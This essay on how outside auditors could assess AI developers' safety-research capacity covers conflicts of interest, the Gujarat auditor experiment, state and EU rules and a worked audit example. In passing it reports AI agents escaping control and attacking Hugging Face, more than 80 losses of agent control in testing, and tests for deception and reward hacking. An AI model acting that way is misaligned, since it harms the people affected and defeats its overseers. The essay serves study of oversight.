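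In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticises Anthropic's programme, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the programme and hopes that other companies will copy it.

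Krell is probably right if the job is to examine every model and every risk, but research capacity is a much smaller subject. Six people with an employee's access could trace 20 findings in a couple of days and, in perhaps another week or two, compare a year of the safety team's computing requests with what it received.

#### What these evaluators could find out about research capacity

METR's team at Anthropic has the best opportunity to examine a developer's capacity for safety research. It can publish findings on the company's practices, which could include how managers respond to safety research. Its staff sit near the people they would need to question, and they might notice things that no document records, such as which meetings safety researchers aren't invited to. It is unknown whether METR will use its access to study these things, since its announced subjects are Anthropic's models,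 risks, incidents and safety practices.

Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure used to score a model) detect the behaviour they are meant to detect. Good tests would be evidence of capable researchers. If the tests are poor, Transluce could ask whether the researchers knew this and had wanted to build better ones, but its access covers only models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documents, not budgets.

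Transluce will also publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. An auditor of research capacity should do the same, because readers would learn something from knowing that a company had refused to show its safety team's computing records.

These are the terms as of late November 2026. Transluce starts in early December and stays for six weeks, so its report can't appear before mid-January 2027 unless it finishes early. Apollo's four-month stay runs into spring.

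## Who should choose, pay and protect the auditors?

An audit of safety-research capacity will be honest only if the auditor gains nothing from a favorable verdict, the company loses something by hiding a weakness, and staff can speak to the auditor without risking their jobs. AI companies have only partly met these conditions so far.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from polluting factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required some factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under this auditee-pays model, the factory chose and paid its auditor. An audit firm couldn't keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for false reports. Even so, factories could buy a report for as little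 as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

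1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

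Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just under it. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator punishes them most harshly.

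Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the client couldn't dismiss it and someone might check its work. The false reports under the old arrangement therefore can't be explained only by factories choosing unusually dishonest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks alone would also be weak, since a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A difference that matters a lot for AI is that Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory, which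 gave factories a reason to respond to honest reports.

Parts of an AI audit would suit back-checks well. A second team could retrace one in five of the research findings that the first team had followed through a company, or recalculate the safety share of compute from the same logs. Judgments of research quality are harder to check because there is no correct answer to compare them against, and two good panels can disagree. Paying reviewers to match a second panel would mostly reward conventional opinions. Random assignment would also be harder with so few qualified auditors, but even choosing at random among three would stop a company from picking the most lenient.

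### Accenture, METR and other evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture was already its commercial partner. Their partnership, announced in December 2025, includes a joint business group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and that the press releases about the evaluation didn't mention a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR, and Accenture only referred it to the press releases.

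The partnership is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Suppose an audit earns a firm $5 million and its other business with the same company earns $200 million. The firm could do the audit for free and still have a strong reason not to upset the client. Research on credit ratings suggests that such incentives matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This doesn't show that Faculty would soften a report, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. But readers can't tell whether a report is favourable because the company did well or because of the partnership.

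A group of evaluators published an open letter that September arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Reuters describes what appears to be the same letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. It also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These evaluators compete with firms like Accenture for this work, so they would benefit from the restriction on other business, but it is still sensible.

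Another possible conflict concerns Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is evidence of independence, but an assessor has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with the company it reviews if that company might one day buy it.

METR avoids most of these ties. It said in one report that it doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. Its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. But METR also disclosed that the free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial". A nonprofit that studies the newest models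 needs the companies to give it access. Refusing their money removes only one of the incentives that the Gujarat experiment changed, because a company can still decide not to invite the same auditor back.

Companies also control the timetable. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

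### Control over what auditors publish

In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

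Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but the companies' replies leave open whether they had asked for more control at first. The terms the companies later announced included most of what they had told Reuters.

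Two of the safeguards under discussion would hinder a review of research capacity. One would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make private interviews impossible if the rule covered interviews. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make evaluators more dependent on a single company and less able to compare safety teams. A compromise would be to let the evaluators' organisation work for several companies but separate the staff who see each company's secrets.

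OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but makes less sense for a finding that safety researchers wait six weeks for chips. If the company gets three months' notice, it can clear the queue just before publication and call the finding out of date. The auditor should publish both the original waiting time and the new one.

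An auditor may also hold back even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped it investigate the attack on Hugging Face, changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A developer would not have this influence over its reviewers if it had no choice about future reviews.

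### Making concealment costly

A company will hide a weakness if revealing it costs more than the expected penalty for being caught:

expected cost of hiding = chance of discovery × penalty if discovered

Suppose admitting to a weak safety team would cost a company $10 million in lost business. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $100 million before honesty is cheaper. If better access lets auditors raise that chance to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough. Good access can therefore partly make up for weak penalties. Regulators can also make honesty cheaper, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations.

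#### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1988 the main trade association of American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, and reported on their own progress. They did not need outside certification, and the association had no serious penalties for members who broke their promises.

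*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that companies with poor records joined to improve their reputations. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in a separate study that members' plants had fewer accidents, possibly because an accident costs the company a lot of money, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

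In the mid-2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors. Both pollution studies cover earlier years, so they can't show whether this helped. Simply comparing pollution before and after wouldn't show it either, because regulation, technology and the membership also changed. Certification may not have helped much, because companies hire their own certifiers, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment, and the certificate covers a company's management system rather than how much it pollutes. An AI developer's safety team could similarly have certified procedures and still have no influence.

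#### Peer review and insurance in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered the grades when setting premiums. Because the operators own the insurer together, each has a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants.

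Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. Peer review probably contributed, but so did better equipment, closer federal regulation and operators' wish to sell more electricity. No experiment separates these causes, or the effect of insurance premiums from that of embarrassment in front of other chief executives. The system also had bad failures, such as at Davis-Besse, where the owner put production ahead of safety despite the reviews and the insurance.

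Nuclear operators had a stronger reason than chemical companies to be strict with one another, because a serious accident at any reactor could lead the government to close them all. AI companies might feel the same pressure after a bad enough accident. But they compete for customers more than most electric utilities did in the 1980s, and a competitor's failure can bring them business, so they would need a financial penalty from outside the industry more than the nuclear operators did.

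#### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

The California lawsuit may show what consequences an AI company faces for concealing information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this accusation, and OpenAI says it has been extensive and transparent in addressing the problem and will keep engaging with the state. If a court penalised obstruction, companies would have a reason to answer inquiries that voluntary evaluators cannot give them. But the suit also uses OpenAI's published research against it, and other companies might respond by writing less down. A regulator that wants candid safety research should therefore penalise companies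 more for hiding a problem than for having one.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company's security staff called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The security staff found that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear, and the dismissals followed a week later.

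Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals from OpenAI to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

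Wang's case seems to be different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, a Bulgarian news report, says that OpenAI cited her access to a manager's email as the reason for firing her. Wang says she received that access for recruitment work and asked the company to remove it afterwards. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately.

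OpenAI's research leaders deny that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They added that many OpenAI researchers work with outside safety organisations without trouble.

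Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both leaking secrets and ordinary caution. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but without them, colleagues deciding whether to speak to an auditor know only that two people whose work involved outside evaluators say they lost their jobs for it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would help honest employees whichever account is correct.

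OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026, with sections on external reporting and on not retaliating against people who raise concerns. An auditor would still have to check what happened to people who relied on the policy, because the expert panel on Boeing found that employees there feared retaliation even though the written procedures were sound.

#### What private interviews and protection would add

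Private interviews let junior staff describe things that no manager would put in a self-assessment, but they work only if the company can't tell who said what. If a panel interviews 5 of a team's 60 researchers and reports a complaint about chips, managers have only five suspects. Interviewing all 60 for half an hour each would take 30 hours and make the source harder to identify. When the panel then looks for confirmation, it should ask for the whole year's computing queue, because asking for one researcher's requests could reveal the source. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo needs attestation or independent confirmation to publish what staff say. This would be less of a problem if Apollo could get such records itself.

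People whose knowledge identifies them, such as the only two researchers on a project, need protection from retaliation as well as privacy. Before the audit, the company could sign a list of subjects that staff may discuss with the auditors, including computing requests, delayed publications and ignored warnings, so that nobody could later call such a conversation a leak. For a year or two afterwards, the company would have to justify any dismissal, demotion or pay cut of an interviewee to an outside arbitrator, who could read confidential evidence. In the OpenAI case, an arbitrator could have examined the messages and the company's investigation and said whether the evidence supported the stated reasons.

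This protection should not cover an employee who gives an auditor model designs that the audit doesn't need, or who passes them to a competitor. Some staff might ask for an interview to protect themselves because they expect to lose their jobs for poor work, and auditors will hear some unfair complaints. Interviewing the whole team reduces both problems, because nobody gains special protection by volunteering and the auditors can compare each complaint with what the rest of the team says.

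### Does voluntary evaluation mostly help the companies?

Some critics argue that outside evaluation currently benefits AI companies more than the public. A company that invites respected evaluators can tell customers and lawmakers that independent experts are examining its work, even though it chooses the evaluators, limits what they see and can ignore their advice. If politicians conclude that the problem is being dealt with, they may delay binding rules, and evaluators who depend on access have little reason to correct that impression. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's November programme, noting that OpenAI and its assessors describe the work as "collaborations". NPR quotes Korbak as saying in response to the programme that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors really get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

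Meyer and Rowan's theory supports this objection, since an outside review, like a safety department, can give a company legitimacy even if the review changes nothing.

Defenders reply that partial access still produces facts that nobody else has. METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI, but the public learned far more about how the agents had behaved than it could have from outside. The reviewers also noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which supplied a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. METR's later report on the pace of research at Anthropic caused alarm and was followed by calls for new regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluations only reassure people. Defenders add that a future law would need experienced auditors and tested methods, and that audits with partial access can help develop both.

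The two sides mostly disagree about whether voluntary reviews delay binding ones or help bring them about. The evidence so far is mixed. The reviews have produced embarrassing findings, but companies have also cited them in their own defence, as OpenAI did when California sued. The objection to voluntary reviews is stronger for research capacity than for tests of models. A model's dangerous behaviour is newsworthy even if the evaluator saw only part of the company, but a report that a safety team has good researchers could reassure people without covering whether anyone listens to those researchers.

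An evaluator can reduce the risk by refusing to give an overall pass and by publishing specific facts and a list of what the company wouldn't show. It should also agree with the company beforehand that, if the company breaks the terms, the evaluator may announce that it has left and why. A company that wants only the reassurance would probably reject those conditions, which would be useful to know.

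### Who could pay instead?

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Several are possible:

| Payer | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Quick to arrange, and already common | The auditor may want to be hired again |
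| Charitable donors | No commercial interest in the result | Donors can lose interest, and the company still controls access |
| A pooled fund that companies join voluntarily | No single company pays its own auditor | Companies can leave after a bad report, or together demand lenient rules |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Steady money that companies can't withdraw | Needs a law, and a body that companies don't control |
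| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover | They care only about losses they would have to pay for |
| A public body with a government budget | Can act for people who are neither customers nor investors | Politicians can cut its budget or replace its leaders |

A small levy would be enough. If developers with combined revenue of $150 billion paid 0.01 percent of it, the fund would receive $15 million a year. An audit by six people over three months takes one and a half person-years of work. Even at $1 million per person-year, including computing and travel, each audit would cost $1.5 million, so the fund could pay for ten a year.

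Insurers are attractive because they profit from judging risk accurately, as the nuclear example suggests. But an insurer that has promised to pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. That limit matters because worry about catastrophes is one of the main reasons to examine safety research. Insurers may also exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle which risks insurance covers, and they want insurers, companies, investors and philanthropists to fund independent checks on the quality of audits.

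Changing who pays achieves little if the company still chooses the auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a nonprofit board that licenses, inspects and can fine the auditors of public companies. A levy, mostly on those companies, funds the board. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. But American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Congress also didn't require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the financial regulator had supported this.

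The closest arrangement to Gujarat's would be a compulsory levy managed by a public body that also assigns the auditors. The body would draw each auditor from a short list of qualified teams, and a company could object to one only by showing a conflict of interest. A second team would check a sample of the auditor's work. Because politicians could pressure the public body, its leaders should have fixed terms, and the auditors should be able to publish without its permission. Until a law creates such a levy, a voluntary pooled fund could work similarly if companies paid several years in advance and couldn't get the money back after a bad report.

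## Do any laws or agreements require such an audit?

No major law or agreement requires an outside audit of a developer's safety-research capacity. The European Union's code of practice commits companies to give enough resources to the people who manage risk, but no auditor has to check that they do. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, mainly to check whether they follow their own published policies.

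### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act by other means.

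*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing research capacity than any other text discussed here. Its safety chapter requires a company's management to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But the chapter gives no figure for what is appropriate. The rule also might not cover a team that studies why models deceive people but has no assigned role in managing risk. The chapter's introductory recitals encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety, but the recitals aren't commitments.

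The rules for teams that evaluate models are more specific. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. Teams need enough computing power to repeat their tests. They also need access to relevant training data and, where appropriate, to the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Before a model goes on sale, the company must normally describe the access and resources it gave these teams in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office gets this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so it could compare one company's evaluation team with another's, though only from the companies' own descriptions.

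The chapter also includes a commitment on who is responsible for systemic risk. A company can meet it by having a board committee oversee that risk and assigning the monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. NASA's arrangement at the Johnson Space Center, where one official assessed his own activities, would not have met that condition. For risk culture, the suggested indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that managers act on internal reports. These are only examples, so a company could choose easier ones.

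The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore carry out a good part of a capacity review by asking what an evaluation team found over a year and how managers responded. But it doesn't have to ask, and the public would see a summary at most.

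### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes both as sharing a template with the Illinois act, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The Illinois act's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

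The California and New York laws mostly require companies to publish information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as common obligations. Neither state requires an outside audit (Latham & Watkins, 2026), so neither has rules on what an auditor must check or who may be one. Readers can learn how a company says it manages catastrophic risk, but not how long its researchers wait for chips. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which gives safety researchers a little more freedom.

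Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with auditors directly. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public registry for AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A registry would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not require auditors to examine developers' capacity for safety research. Neither bill had created an audit requirement in California by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins compared state laws.

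### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

#### What the auditor must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these and related duties, and must explain any material departure.

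The audit could cover research capacity if the company's own framework makes promises about it, such as guaranteeing its safety researchers a month with every new model. If the framework promises only "appropriate internal review", the auditor has almost nothing to check. A cautious company will probably prefer the vaguer wording, especially since it can be fined for breaking its own framework.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. This assessment could cover actual influence if the auditor examines what happened to past objections. But an auditor could also claim to have assessed empowerment after checking only the written powers, and an audit of that kind would probably have passed NASA before the Columbia accident.

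#### Who may audit, and what they can see

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are stricter than those AI companies now work under, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, much as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The act doesn't define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify a firm.

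The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. A strict limit on notes would make it hard for the auditor to trace 20 research findings through a year of messages.

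The act guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention interviews. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to managers and certain colleagues at the company, but it doesn't list auditors among the recipients. A researcher who tells an auditor that her team can't get chips may be protected by other laws, but she can't rely on this act.

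#### What the public gets

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general normally get the redacted copy too, so they see less of a company's report than the European AI Office does.

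Penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, admitting to a weak safety team would cost a company $10 million in lost business, so a $1 million fine wouldn't make honesty cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent, if the damaging part isn't redacted.

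Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of administering the act. A compulsory levy like this could pay for independent audits, but in Illinois the money goes to the agency and companies pay their auditors separately.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor and a board committee.

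The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, under which an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Monitoring is partly a product of safety research, so an auditor who found it broken would learn something about the research or about how the company uses it. But the auditor could approve working controls at a company whose researchers had asked for better ones and not received them. The internal team has a similar task, and the companies promise to "empower" it but don't say whether it could stop a launch.

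The accord has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They also accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops.

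Any of the companies could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring an evaluator for a narrow task. OpenAI already cites the accord as a reason for its embedded programme, in which it decides most of what the evaluators see. It is therefore too early to agree with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

### The FRONTIER Act

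A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give outside reviewers more to judge. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican), Scott Franklin (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its requirements include independent audits and incident reporting, and they grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

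According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the measure would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This goes further than checking whether the company follows its own policy. A careful reviewer would have to consider the company's researchers, though a less careful one could answer by reading only test results and procedures.

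The government would license competing reviewers and could revoke a licence if a reviewer's work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competition would let methods improve faster than a fixed legal test would. Competition might also reward leniency if companies choose their reviewers, so the quality of reviews would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

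OpenAI supports the audit requirement but told CBS News that it hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte also thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, the legislation would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it passes before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin.

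### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can force a company to reveal things that no current law obliges it to show an auditor. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that the company's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance.

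Attorney General Rob Bonta blames OpenAI's internal culture for the attack on Hugging Face and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure should not be read as 80 confirmed attacks.

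OpenAI rejects the state's portrayal. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous when it tested them without adequate safeguards. To prove that, the state's lawyers would probably have to establish what OpenAI's researchers had told their managers. In a civil suit, each side can demand documents and question the other's employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. If researchers asked for the missing monitoring before July, their messages should show it. This process would be a form of decision tracing that a court could enforce without OpenAI's consent.

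But each side's lawyers would present the messages that helped their case, whereas an auditor would take a random sample. Neither side would have much reason to ask whether the team's research was any good. The court could also keep trade secrets out of the public record, and the sides might settle before any of the evidence became public.

The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it might count violations in other ways. Bonta is also asking for a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could matter more. The order could in principle include outside checks on how managers respond to safety researchers.

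The suit might also give voluntary promises some legal weight, because it treats OpenAI's safety statements as claims made to consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit under the White House accord but never arranged one could face a similar complaint.

### Which components each instrument could reach

In this table, "if promised" means that the component counts only if the company's own framework includes a commitment about it. The entries for the suit depend on whether the case gets far enough for the lawyers to request evidence, and on what they request.

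| Instrument | People | Computing power | Access | Freedom | Influence | Quality and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary way to meet binding duties) | Yes, for evaluation teams | Yes, for evaluation teams and risk managers | Yes, for evaluation teams | Partly, through staff surveys and protection from retaliation | Partly, if the AI Office asks for key decisions | Partly, for evaluations |
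| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (no outside audit) | If promised | If promised | If promised | Partly, through California's protection for staff who report dangers | If promised | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | If promised | If promised | If promised | Partly, through protection for staff who report to the state | Yes, through the powers of senior staff | No |
| White House accord (no legal force) | No | No | No | No | Partly, through the board committee | Partly, if controls fail |
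| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Partly, through the adequacy of safety measures |
| California's suit (OpenAI only) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, through messages and testimony | Unlikely |

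## How would a complete audit run, step by step?

This section illustrates a complete audit using an invented AI developer, Larkfield, and invented figures. Larkfield has 2,400 employees, a flagship model called Heron and, by its own account, 45 full-time safety researchers. Nobody is known to have run an audit in exactly this form, but most of its parts already exist in academic reviews, published proposals for auditing AI companies, or the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators in autumn 2026.

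Two groups do the work. A records team of four checks documents and interviews staff, and a panel of five researchers judges the research.

| Weeks | Step | Who does it | Auditors' working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Terms of reference and choice of panel | Lead auditor and a committee of Larkfield's board | 10 |
| 4–7 | Self-assessment report | Larkfield writes it while the auditors prepare | 5 |
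| 8–12 | Document requests and checks | Records team (60 days); panel reads research (20 days) | 80 |
| 13 | Site visit | Panel for three days, records team for five | 35 |
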